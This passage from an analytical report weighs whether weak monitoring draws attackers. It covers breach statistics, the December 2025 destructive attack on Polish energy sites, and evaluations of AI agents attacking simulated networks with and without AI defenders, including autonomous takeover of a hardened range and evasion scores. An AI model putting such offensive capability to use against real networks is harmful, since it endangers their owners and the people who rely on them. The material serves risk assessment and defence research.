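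The previous year's report, Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025), found that organisations had fully fixed about 54% of flaws in perimeter devices, in a median of 32 days. For all known exploited flaws, the median was also 32 days, but the share fully fixed was 38%. On this evidence, owners patched perimeter devices about as quickly as other systems, and more completely.

Kutscher nevertheless reports that edge devices are often patched late and that organisations can leave them out of their patching programmes entirely. The two accounts are compatible if Verizon's figures come mostly from devices that organisations remember to scan, since forgotten devices would not appear in the figures. Even prompt patching may not be enough, because the median time before mass exploitation of edge-device flaws was zero days, according to Security Magazine's coverage of Verizon's 2025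 edition.

Appliances may also have flaws that are easier to find. Charrier and colleagues found that basic programming errors, such as failing to check input properly, were common among the security and networking products that attackers exploited. If these flaws are fairly easy to discover, a spy who uses a zero-day on a gateway may not be going to much extra effort to stay hidden, so the attack doesn't necessarily show that the spy cares a great deal about secrecy.

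Attackers also have reason to target devices that other systems trust. A firewall or VPN gateway handles other machines' traffic and often stores login details, so it would be worth attacking even if it were constantly monitored. Attackers can also use a device as a relay, so that attacks on other victims appear to come from its owner. Verizon reports that this has happened to outdated mobile-network routers, which utilities, mines and oil companies install to connect remote sites. Its internet scans between June and October 2025 found 45,000 to 50,000 outdated wireless modems with a management page that anyone could reach. Default passwords and old flaws make such devices easy to break into, though a relay is also more useful if its owner doesn't notice it for months.

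Trust and exposure therefore explain much of attackers' interest in appliances, but not why UNC5807 habitually kept its riskiest actions away from places where an alarm was likely. This habit is better evidence of a preference for weak monitoring than any of the breach percentages, though it concerns only one group.

If weak monitoring were the main attraction for attackers, they would often attack industrial controllers, which are also poorly monitored. Verizon says that information about operational technology (OT) incidents is too sparse for a detailed analysis. It recorded almost 800 incidents at utilities, mines and oil and gas producers, but calls them only "OT-adjacent", and an attack on a utility's email would presumably count. Few recorded attacks on controllers could mean that attackers find them hard to reach, understand or make money from, or that attacks on them go unnoticed.

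### Spies and criminals

Spies have the most reason to prefer poorly monitored systems, because they may need months of access. In Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report, about 70% of espionage breaches began with an exploited flaw, according to DomainTools, compared with 20% of breaches overall. Spies therefore used such flaws more often than other attackers did, although not all of the flaws were in appliances.

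However, only 12% of the more complex intrusions in Verizon's 2026 edition were espionage, while 88% had a financial motive. If spies used appliances in half of their intrusions and criminals in 5% of theirs, appliances would feature in only about 10% of the total. Spies could therefore strongly prefer appliances even if appliances were not a common target overall. A developer worried mainly about state espionage should weight appliances much more heavily than one worried mainly about ransomware.

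Criminals do attack appliances. AWS has linked a 2026 ransomware campaign to a critical flaw in software that manages firewalls. Charrier and colleagues attributed nine of the 2025 zero-days to groups that were probably or certainly after money, and say that such groups exploited a substantial number of flaws in business products. But business products include ordinary servers. Also, a criminal who can make money from any of several hundred victims has little need to choose the least monitored.

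Criminals also benefit less from some kinds of weak monitoring. A thief who plans to finish by tomorrow cares whether security software will block the attack tonight, but not much whether logs would reveal it next month. A spy cares about both. Better log storage on a gateway might therefore deter spies but make little difference to a ransomware group.

The group that deploys ransomware often doesn't choose the point of entry. In Mandiant's 2025 ransomware cases, the most common starting point was an earlier break-in by someone else, at 30%, up from 15% in 2024. If the ransomware group took whatever access was available, the device where the attack began is weak evidence of which systems that group prefers.

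### Intrusions that nobody counts

All of these figures come from detected intrusions. Intrusions on unmonitored systems are the least likely to be detected, so the counts are least reliable for the systems that matter most to this question.

Suppose attackers break into 100 desktops and 100 appliances, and defenders notice 80% of the desktop intrusions and 20% of the appliance intrusions, as in the earlier worked example. Investigators would count 80 desktops and 20 appliances, so appliances would appear to make up a fifth of the intrusions when they made up half. Charrier and colleagues say their count of 14 zero-days in edge devices is probably too low for this reason.

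According to Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to the 2026 edition of Verizon's breach report, a breach appears in the report only if the attack succeeds, somebody notices it, the record is detailed enough, and one of Verizon's contributors has that record. Verizon's percentages are therefore shares of known breaches, and they don't measure how likely an attacker is to choose a particular kind of system.

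The requirement for detail probably hides attacks on appliances in a second way. If an intruder breaks in through a gateway that keeps no useful logs, the owner may discover the theft from a server but never learn how the intruder entered. Because Verizon leaves unknown values out of its percentages, the case would then count towards servers but not towards the figures on how attackers get in. Mandiant's finding that 32% of intrusions began with exploits has the same limitation, because it covers only cases in which investigators identified the starting point.

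Ransomware has the opposite problem, since the attackers announce themselves. It features in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 edition but in 13% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. The two define their cases differently, but the size of the gap suggests that ransomware's share depends heavily on who collects the cases. Verizon now gathers records in bulk from ransomware groups' activity and from large public campaigns, and acknowledges that ransomware may be overrepresented.

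Counting bias can also produce a false trend. If owners found 10% of intrusions on network devices one year and 33% the next, perhaps because a publicised campaign made them look, the recorded number would more than triple even if the number of attacks stayed the same. The rise from 1.5% to 5% is about that large, and Verizon's figures can't show whether it came from better searching or more attacks. Both may have contributed, since Kutscher also believes, from Mandiant's casework, that attacks on network devices have become more common.

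Attacks on appliances are therefore probably more common than the 5% suggests, but the bias doesn't show how much more common they are or why attackers chose appliances. A missing record is equally consistent with a spy who chose the appliance because it was poorly monitored and a criminal who happened to guess a weak password.

### Whether protecting one system moves attacks to another

If attackers respond to monitoring, protecting one class of system may push them towards another. This displacement would make the total reduction in attacks smaller than the number stopped on the protected systems.

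The clearest example is ransomware attacks on hypervisors, which often can't run standard EDR. On an ordinary computer, EDR can now often block ransomware as it starts, and Kutscher reports that ransomware groups increasingly attack the hypervisor instead. The malware that Mandiant saw most often in its 2025 ransomware investigations can attack hypervisors. Weak monitoring is probably not the only reason groups target them, since disabling one hypervisor can disable every virtual computer on it, which puts more pressure on the victim to pay.

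Browsers were protected by hardening rather than monitoring. Charrier and colleagues found that browsers accounted for less than 10% of zero-days in 2025, a marked fall from 2021 and 2022, which they take as a sign that browser makers' hardening efforts are working. Over the past year, zero-days in operating systems rose from 31 to 39. In the cases they examined where attackers escaped a browser's sandbox, the attackers used flaws in the underlying operating system or hardware, not general flaws in the sandbox. However, some of the rise may come from attacks that now need several flaws instead of one, and Charrier and colleagues think attackers have also become better at hiding browser attacks.

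The evidence from phishing is mixed. In Mandiant's cases, email phishing fell from 22% of attack starting points in 2022 to 6% in 2025, while phishing by phone call reached 11%. Kutscher connects the change to better automatic filtering of email, which can't stop a persuasive caller. But Mandiant also revised its phishing categories in 2025, and phishing held steady at 16% in Verizon's much larger collection, so any displacement wasn't universal.

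Attackers can also stay on the same systems and change their tools. Beacon, a well-known hacking program, appeared in 28% of Mandiant's investigations in 2021 and 2% in 2025. Verizon observes a similar decline and attributes it to defenders getting better at detecting such tools. In the complex intrusions Verizon studied, attackers' use of legitimate remote-support software grew by 240% in a year. Better monitoring of desktops may therefore have driven some attackers to other devices and led others to disguise their activity as ordinary IT support.

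The effect of displacement depends on where the attacks go. Suppose better logging drives 100 dangerous attempts away from appliances, where defenders would have stopped 10 of them. If all 100 move to desktops, where defenders stop 60%, successes fall from 90 to 40. If they all move to unmonitored hypervisors, successes rise to 100.

A proper test of whether attackers prefer poorly monitored systems would require counting attacks on two groups of systems before and after one group gained monitoring, but the recorded counts would also change because better monitoring detects more attacks. The US electricity grid may eventually offer a rough test, because its most critical sites must start monitoring their internal traffic two years before less critical ones. If attackers simply move to wherever monitoring is weaker, attacks on the less critical sites should increase during those two years,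 although those sites will also be less able to detect them.

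## One attacker against protected and unprotected systems in Poland

On 29 December 2025, an attacker tried to destroy data and equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar sites, two heat and power plants and a manufacturing company. The attacker ran the same data-destroying program at the larger plant and at some of the wind and solar sites. EDR software stopped the program at the plant, but the program destroyed data at those wind and solar sites. This is the closest public case to a test of one tool against different levels of monitoring, although the sites also differed in other ways that make the result harder to interpret.

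Most of the evidence comes from the *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by CERT Polska, one of Poland's three national computer emergency response teams. CERT Polska concludes that one actor carried out all the attacks it describes, and links that actor to a group that The Hacker News connects with Russia's FSB intelligence agency. The EU and the UK also blamed the FSB in July, according to Ormiston's *Paris to summon Russia envoy over vast cyber campaign* (2026). However, ESET, which makes the plant's EDR, has medium confidence that Sandworm, a different Russian group, carried out the destructive part. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* gives a similar attribution.

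The disagreement over who ran the program hardly affects the comparison, which depends more on the program itself. CERT Polska compared a copy from the plant with one from a wind or solar site and found no difference that would change what the program did.

### What the attacker damaged

The larger plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Its antivirus software didn't detect the program. The EDR reacted only once the program began to alter decoy files, which exist only to trigger an alert when changed. By then the program was running on more than 100 machines. The EDR stopped the overwriting on them, but some data had probably already been lost. The attacker tried again the same day with a slightly modified version, which also failed.

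ESET counts three versions of the program and says its product appears to have interfered with all of them. ESET has a commercial interest in saying so, but CERT Polska, which has none, also credits the EDR with blocking the attack.

The attacker used other means to overwrite parts of the servers' disks, and CERT Polska found traces of permanent data destruction on disks attached to one server. CERT Polska doesn't report that EDR prevented any of this. EDR therefore stopped the program, but not everything the attacker did that day.

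At some of the wind and solar sites, the program destroyed data on the computers that show operators the state of the equipment. The attacker also disabled controllers, which cut the sites off from the companies that run the local grid.

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* added the smaller heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 people. The attacker stopped a turbine there, and the plant's staff restarted it.

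| Target | Known monitoring | Damage | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger heat and power plant | EDR | Overwriting halted on more than 100 machines; data destroyed on at least one server's disks | Heat supply |
| Wind and solar sites | Some local logs; use of EDR unknown; typically nobody on site | Some operator computers and many controllers disabled; remote communication lost | Electricity generation |
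| Smaller heat and power plant | Some network logs; staff on site | Turbine and water treatment stopped for a short time | Heat and electricity supply to customers |

The manufacturing company doesn't belong in the comparison, because the attacker used a different program there and CERT Polska doesn't describe how much damage it did. But it was the only target where investigators saw signs of AI help. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote most of that program, including a routine that was apparently meant to save time but slowed the program down. One inefficient routine from 2025 is weak evidence of how much AI can help attackers now.

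### Why this is not a clean experiment

CERT Polska doesn't say whether the operator computers at the wind and solar sites had EDR, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. Few industrial networks have meaningful monitoring, so it is reasonable to guess that these computers didn't have EDR. But if some did, the comparison would be between EDR that worked and EDR that failed.

Passwords, which fall under hardness in the terms used earlier, also affected the outcome. The attacker tried and failed to get into operator computers whose passwords differed from the one the attacker knew, and left them undamaged. A site with no monitoring could therefore have suffered less damage than a site with some.

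Luck probably played a part too. The attack on the wind and solar sites was at least partly automated. When it failed on one device, it didn't continue to the remaining devices in that part of the network, so some equipment may have survived only because the attacker never reached it.

The controllers can't be compared with the plant's computers, because the attacker disabled the controllers by other means and EDR seldom runs on such devices. The plant's success against a program that destroys files on ordinary computers is weak evidence of how it would have handled an attack on its own controllers.

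The owners also differed. Dragos observes that small, scattered energy sites have tighter budgets, depend heavily on remote access and are often too small for security regulations to apply. An owner who can pay for EDR can usually also pay someone to change passwords and check settings, so a better outcome wouldn't be due to EDR alone.

The result at the larger plant is still good evidence because it doesn't depend on the comparison. The program was overwriting files until the EDR intervened. The damaged operator computers rule out the possibility that the program was faulty and would have failed everywhere.

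The 100-plus machines belonged to one organisation, used one EDR product and faced one attacker on one day, so they are closer to a single trial than to 100 independent ones. This outcome would be likely whether the probability of stopping the attack was 60% or 95%, so a developer can't use the case to decide which figure to use for well-monitored computers.

### The earlier alerts at the larger plant

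Months earlier, between March and July 2025, an intruder explored the plant's network, showed particular interest in the industrial systems and tried to steal login details. The plant's EDR detected a probable theft attempt. In the second half of July, the intruder copied the plant's central database of user accounts.

Suspicious activity resumed late in the year, and the EDR again detected traces of the attacker's tools. According to ESET, the attacker tried again to steal login details in early December. On 29 December, the attacker still had enough access to launch a destructive program across the plant's network.

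CERT Polska couldn't fully confirm that the same intruder was responsible for both periods. It leans towards a single, patient actor, because the first intruder studied the industrial systems and then went quiet after stealing the account database. If so, the attacker first got in at least seven months before trying to destroy anything. Otherwise, the defenders still had several weeks of warning.

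CERT Polska doesn't describe what the plant did about its alerts, so its account doesn't show whether this case resembles that of the US federal agency, whose staff never saw an alert, or Capita, whose staff responded too slowly. The plant's staff may have missed the alerts, or they may have investigated, removed the intruder and believed the matter closed. The plant's monitoring would deserve a better rating if they had removed the intruder, although the attacker was able to act in December either way.

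The third test of monitoring maturity is whether defenders act before the harm occurs. The plant did well on this test for the destruction of data but failed it for the theft of information, because the intruder had already taken sensitive material about its operations.

Automatic measures didn't stop the attack on Capita, but at the Polish plant they stopped the program without anyone having to read an alert in the week between Christmas and New Year. Still, it was late to be depending on them. ESET notes that defending a network becomes extremely difficult once an intruder has the highest level of access. Acting on the earlier alerts could also have protected the servers, and perhaps the stolen information.

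The wind and solar sites also had warnings. On 8 December, the attacker changed settings on operator computers. One manufacturer later recovered part of the logs from its controllers. These showed that on 25 December someone had been searching the network and trying to log in at every affected site that used the controllers. The controllers partly passed the first test because they recorded the preparations, but apparently nobody was reading the records.

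CERT Polska couldn't recover complete logs from the compromised network appliances at any of the wind and solar sites, because the attacker had reset all the appliances. Copies of the logs stored elsewhere would have survived.

### Weak protection and limited harm

The sites with the weakest protection suffered the most equipment damage, but this had little effect on the public. The wind and solar sites kept generating electricity throughout, but according to a CISA alert quoted by CyberScoop, the grid operator could no longer control or monitor them as intended.

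That alert uses "monitor" in a different sense, meaning that the grid operator was watching the sites' electrical output and equipment rather than looking for intruders. The attack ended that monitoring, but the sites may never have been monitored for intruders.

CERT Polska judges that the attacker had enough access to put generation at risk, but losing the output of all 30 sites at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. That conclusion depends on the grid's spare capacity that day. The same access to many more sites, or to sites in a country with less reserve capacity, might have mattered much more.

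The larger plant had better protection. It also had more at stake, because the attack came during snowstorms and low temperatures. Polish politicians described the danger differently. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, a senior minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. Dragos reports that Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the system was never at risk. The minister may have been referring to the plant's customers, and Tusk to the national grid.

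Neither statement establishes what would have happened without EDR. ESET found nothing in the program that targeted industrial equipment, so wiping the plant's computers would not necessarily have stopped the heating. The harm EDR prevented could have ranged from an expensive rebuild of the computer network to half a million customers losing heat in midwinter.

The larger plant probably deserved more caution than the wind and solar sites, despite its EDR, because so many people depended on it for heat. A rating based on monitoring alone would have made the wind and solar sites the greater concern.

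### Whether people watching the process count as monitoring

At the smaller plant, the intruder was active from about 5:30 a.m. on 29 December. At around 7:00, the steam turbine and the system that treats water for the plant's own use stopped. Staff began restoring the equipment at about 7:30 and ended the outage quickly enough that no customer lost heat or electricity.

They did this without realising anyone had attacked them. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant assumed one of their engineers had made a mistake, and reported the event for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks that day, and then spent more than three months confirming it.

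The staff noticed only the stopped turbine, but the plant's logs had recorded earlier signs of the intruder. They showed failed attempts to log in to the firewall from 18 December, a search of the internal network on 21 December and connections to three controllers on 25 December. A security team that recognised any of these signs would have had four to eleven days to act.

Mistaking the attack for a contractor's error was also risky, because it gave staff no reason to lock anyone out. The intruder stayed in the network until about 10:10, more than two and a half hours after the repairs began, and near the end looked at the plant's control system, probably to see what the attack had achieved. If the intruder had attacked the restored controllers again, the outage might have lasted much longer.

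The repairs also destroyed evidence. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, which shortened the outage but deleted the logs. That was reasonable with a turbine stopped in December, though staff who suspected an attack might have tried to save the logs first.

Under the definition of monitoring maturity, the staff fail the recognition test. But they acted soon enough to protect customers, so it would be wrong to treat the plant as though nobody had been there. In the earlier formula, their response fits best under harm per success, because the attacker succeeded in stopping the turbine and the staff made that success much less harmful. Someone who defines the harm as customers losing heat could instead count the attack as stopped, but should not then also count the staff's response as reducing the harm per success.

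How much such staff would reduce the risk at another site depends on the attack. The turbine's failure was visible and reversible, and the plant had usable backups. An attacker could instead have copied documents without disturbing anything in the control room, as the intruder at the larger plant did for months. An attack that physically breaks a machine may leave staff with nothing to restore.

An attack that staff mistake for a fault is also unlikely to enter the statistics. If the turbine had stopped on a day with no other attacks to arouse suspicion, the recorded cause might still be a contractor's error. CERT Polska concludes that organisations should report unexplained failures as well as confirmed incidents. According to The Record, this goes further than the EU's NIS2 law requires.

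The wind and solar sites didn't have this human safeguard. Substations like the ones attacked are typically unstaffed, and the attack disconnected the people who normally monitored them remotely.

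## AI agents tested on simulated networks with and without defences

The attack in Poland happened once, and the sites it hit differed in more than their monitoring. A cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks, can avoid both problems because researchers can run an attack ten times, then add a defender and run it again. But most published range tests of AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) have had nobody defending the network, so they measure how far an agent can get but not whether anyone would have stopped it.

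### How researchers score an attack

The simplest score is whether the agent reaches its final goal. Many agents never get that far, so researchers also give partial credit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, divides an attack into a chain of steps and counts how many the agent completes. Other researchers count the machines the agent fully controls, or the hidden "flags" it finds, which are pieces of data it can read only after breaking into the machine that holds them.

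An agent's results can vary between attempts, so AISI repeats each test. AISI also limits how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) the agent can use, so an agent that fails might have succeeded with a higher limit. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

All these scores measure progress, so an agent that sets off many alerts can score as highly as one that sets off none. In the earlier formula, testing on an undefended range gives an estimate of p, the share of attempts that reach the point of harm, with s, the stop probability, set to zero.

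Leaving out s could matter a great deal in a long attack, because every step gives defenders another chance to stop it. Suppose an agent completes a 32-step attack in 60% of attempts on an undefended network. If defenders had a 5% chance of stopping it at each step, about 19% of those successful attempts would get through, and the success rate would fall to about 12%. This assumes the chances at each step are independent, which is optimistic, because a security team that doesn't read the first alert, like the one at the US federal agency, may not read later ones.

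### The office range and the industrial range

AISI's office range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small corporate network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

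A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview couldn't finish it in April. Because the model got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, AISI didn't conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Real attackers also often have to get through ordinary IT to reach a controller.

Models soon got past the IT sections. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be partly luck, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before. A model that can finish a range like Cooling Tower might supply some of the industrial skills that an ordinary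 intruder lacks.

Both networks were small and undefended, and the agents started with access to them. The ranges also didn't penalise actions that would trigger security alerts. In April, AISI therefore said it couldn't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. It planned to build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response.

### Zero Energy, a hardened network

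AISI published the results from its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, so an agent has to find a weakness that the designers didn't know about or didn't think mattered.

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI built the simulation with the security company SpecterOps, and that the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The network has separate sections for corporate work, management and research. It also has protected internal traffic, security software on its machines and a dedicated computer for the most sensitive administrative work. The agents had to gain administrative control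 of the research section without instructions on how to do it.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed in every run | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

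A model that succeeds in all twelve attempts may still have a true success rate below 100%. If the true rate were 78%, it would succeed in all twelve about 5% of the time. But the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack on such a network. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the results therefore don't reflect how the models perform in public use. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI had also switched off a group of Windows protections that worked badly with its simulation software.

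The most important flaw was a misconfigured router that let the agents reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI agent could get past the VPN gateway or firewall that would normally protect the edge of such a network.

Other differences could make Zero Energy easier or harder to attack than a real network. It has none of the old, half-forgotten equipment that gives attackers easier ways into most organisations. It also has no real users, and the ordinary activity of thousands of employees can make an intruder harder to notice. The network is small and doesn't use cloud services, on which most organisations rely. AISI thinks that larger budgets, better supporting software or a person guiding the agent could improve the results further. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker,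 so the figures aren't estimates of uplift for someone who already knows how to hack.

### Hardened but not actively defended

Zero Energy's security software ran automatically. The range had no security team, and neither people nor AI responded to incidents. The range included some of what AISI had planned in April, but not the real-time response.

Such a network can pass the second and third of the three tests of monitoring maturity only when software recognises an action as hostile and blocks it automatically. Automatic blocking wasn't enough to stop the attack in any of the 23 completed Astra runs. Automatic protection did stop the program meant to destroy data at the larger Polish plant, but overwriting files in bulk is easy to notice. Gaining control of accounts is more like the earlier theft of that plant's account database, which the same protection didn't prevent.

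A staffed network might have done better than Zero Energy. The fastest run lasted more than five hours, and the median GPT-6 Astra run lasted nearly two days. A team watching for alerts would have had time to respond if the agents set them off early, but would have made little difference if they set off none. A test with no responders can't distinguish between these possibilities, so the 100% success rate is much better evidence of how hard the network was to break into than of how often defenders would have stopped the attack.

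AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's view that both models meet its Critical threshold. OpenAI words that threshold in terms of "hardened" targets rather than monitored ones, so Zero Energy is a suitable test of it. But the monitoring at Zero Energy was unstaffed, so the results don't show that good monitoring no longer protects anyone.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, hints at what monitoring might still achieve. The model scored 100% in both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In evasion, it scored 52%, compared with Sol's 51%. The newer model was better at attacking but hardly better at avoiding defences. Google DeepMind's much older tests of Gemini 2.0 Flash found the opposite imbalance.

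If the newer pattern holds on real networks, progress in AI is raising p faster than it is lowering s, and active monitoring will stay useful for longer than hardening. The evidence is thin because it comes from one company's test questions and two models, and evasion scores don't account for an attacker's speed.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI then reported that the same model had broken into a hardened network in every completed run. The results may differ because the evaluators gave the model different amounts of time or meant different things by "hardened", or because of the router fault at Zero Energy. Whatever the reason, a developer who had treated hardened systems as safe because of Irregular's finding would have been too confident.

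### AI defenders that respond during an attack

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacking AI agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, first on undefended simulated networks and then on the same networks with AI agents defending them. The defending agents could watch for intrusions, block connections, stop programs, change passwords and isolate machines.

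In the simpler tests, the attacker had an hour to capture flags. The defence was an agent on a single machine, a separate agent on every machine, or a central agent with administrative access to the whole network. The last two gave the same results.

| Network | No defender | One machine defended | Whole network defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

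Defending one machine achieved little because the attacker could usually use a similar machine nearby. In one such test, the attacker captured 21 flags, one more than with no defender, so differences of one or two flags probably mean nothing. Defending the whole network was completely effective, and the central agent cost less than $7 per session.

These zeros reflect hardening more than monitoring. The defending agents finished their first round of hardening within 15 minutes, while the attacker had needed at least 22 minutes to capture its first flag on the undefended networks. The defenders therefore closed the weaknesses before the attacker could use them, without having to notice an attack. On the larger network, they also made every server unreachable, which gave the same security as unplugging everything and would have halted a real company's work.

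Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then used two more realistic networks, designed for professional and military training. Each defender had a 30-minute head start, full documentation, administrative passwords and access to the monitoring system, while the attacker had to discover the network for itself. The attacker and one defender used Claude Opus 4.6, while the other defender used alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own computers.

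| Network | Defender | Duration | Machines fully controlled by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Healthcare provider and government agency | None | About 48 h over several sessions | 16, some outside the original 15 |
| Healthcare provider and government agency | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
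| Healthcare provider and government agency | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

The best evidence for monitoring comes from the Opus 4.6 defender on the healthcare and government network. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it by minute 48. The attacker spent another six hours trying to get back in and failed. This defence passed all three tests of monitoring maturity, and few human teams could match its speed overnight.

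The alias2-mini defender got the same score on that network without containing the attack. It put its blocking rules on the wrong machine and watched the wrong part of the network. The attacker failed mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts. Those protections might also have kept the attacker out for several hours if the Opus defender had done nothing, so its quick detection may not fully explain its success.

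The difference between 16 machines lost without the defence and none with it is also less dramatic than it looks, because the attacker needed about 48 hours in total to control all 16. In its first undefended session, which lasted just over four hours, it gained only three machines, all firewalls. The fairest reading is that the defence prevented a slow loss that would have started with the network appliances.

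On the technology company's network, the alias2-mini agent detected the attacker after about 20 minutes and the Opus agent after about two hours, but alias2-mini did worse. It left the most important weaknesses open and eventually locked itself out of its own computer, so the attacker gained as many machines as with no defender. The Opus agent had changed passwords across the network, which slowed the attack and nearly halved the damage, but it still lost because it had failed to secure the monitoring system. A short dwell time helped very little here without an effective response, as at Capita.

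A threefold delay could still matter to an owner with human staff. An attack that takes twelve hours instead of four is much more likely to be under way when the next shift arrives and can take over from the AI.

The study's summary gives attacker success with defenders as 0–55%, but that range leaves out the weaker results, including alias2-mini's failure on the technology company's network. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, though they report its failures in detail. The researchers appear to have run each defended combination on the realistic networks only once. The attacker was weak by current standards, since Opus 4.6 had completed only half the steps of The Last Ones on average. An Astra-class attacker might have overcome defences that held against Opus 4.6.

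### Tests against human security teams

Few results come from tests in which a human team responded to the attack, and the clearest recent example also had human attackers. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that testers from CISA gained control of the whole network domain at two organisations. Only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion.

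These organisations would have received the same score on an unstaffed range, because the testers got through in both. The staffed test shows a large difference between them. It also shows that stopping an intrusion once may not be enough, since the testers eventually succeeded against the better team too. A criminal might have given up and tried another victim, but testers have a reason to carry on.

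Two organisations are too few to estimate a stop probability for a whole class of system. A useful experiment would run the same AI agent many times against the same network, with a security team on duty in half of the runs and not told when the attack would begin. This would be expensive, because a team has to stay alert for hours or days per run and will learn from earlier attacks. AI defenders are much cheaper to test repeatedly, but the contrast between Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini suggests that results from one defender can't be applied to another.

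### How long a lower risk rating can last

Protected systems get a lower risk rating partly because they are hard to break into and partly because they are monitored, but the first reason appears to be weakening quickly. The AI-assisted attacker who broke into more than 600 firewalls in early 2026 tended to give up on patched systems. By November, a general-purpose model could break into AISI's best-secured network for $168. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and GPT-6 Astra always succeeded, with no intermediate stage that could have served as a warning.

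AISI's broader measurements also suggest that such ratings will go out of date quickly. AISI measures the length of a cybersecurity task by how long a human expert would need, and estimates the longest tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. The first rate implies a nearly threefold increase in a year and the second an almost sixfold one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

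However, the trend can't be used to set an expiry date. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, so the test was too easy to measure the best models properly. The tasks are also self-contained exercises, and AISI cautions that they don't show how these abilities will translate to defended, real-world systems.

For monitoring, it is more useful to compare the attack's speed with the defenders'. If the first alert came halfway through an attack like those on Zero Energy, defenders would have about 21 hours left in the median GPT-6 Astra run, less than 8 in the median GPT-6.2 Astra run, and less than 3 in GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. An office-hours team that missed an alert at five in the afternoon and read it at nine the next morning would be in time only in the first case. The same team could therefore deserve a good rating against GPT-6 Astra and a poor one against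 GPT-6.2 Astra. A defender that reliably contains an attack within an hour would be in time in all three cases.

Defenders will get better models too. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that tests with both sides will stay challenging as models improve, because attackers and defenders draw on the same AI progress. That is a good argument about tests, but owners of real networks have to install an AI defender, give it access and trust it not to shut down the business, while attackers only have to wait for a stronger model.

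The benefit would also be uneven. The AI defenders in these experiments relied on detailed records and administrative access to the machines they protected. A desktop with EDR can provide both, but many gateways and controllers provide neither. Better AI defenders could therefore widen the security gap between monitored and unmonitored systems, even as better AI attackers make EDR protection less reassuring.

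A lower rating should be tied to the strongest model tested against that kind of defence, and reviewed whenever a clearly stronger model appears. An annual review would be too slow. In less than eight months, AISI's hardest test went from The Last Ones, which the best model finished in 3 of 10 attempts, to Zero Energy, which two models solved every time.

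## Deciding whether to help with a request

A reviewer has to work out what the requested help would do before deciding how a monitoring rating should count. A poor rating can be a reason to withhold an attack tool but also a reason to supply a repair guide, so even an up-to-date rating can't determine on its own what a model should do.

### Seven steps

1. Identify the kind of help. It may get an attacker further, make an attack quieter or faster, or help an owner protect or inspect a system.
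2. Establish the target. If the request doesn't identify one, treat it as unknown and use an average over the systems that attackers are likely to choose.
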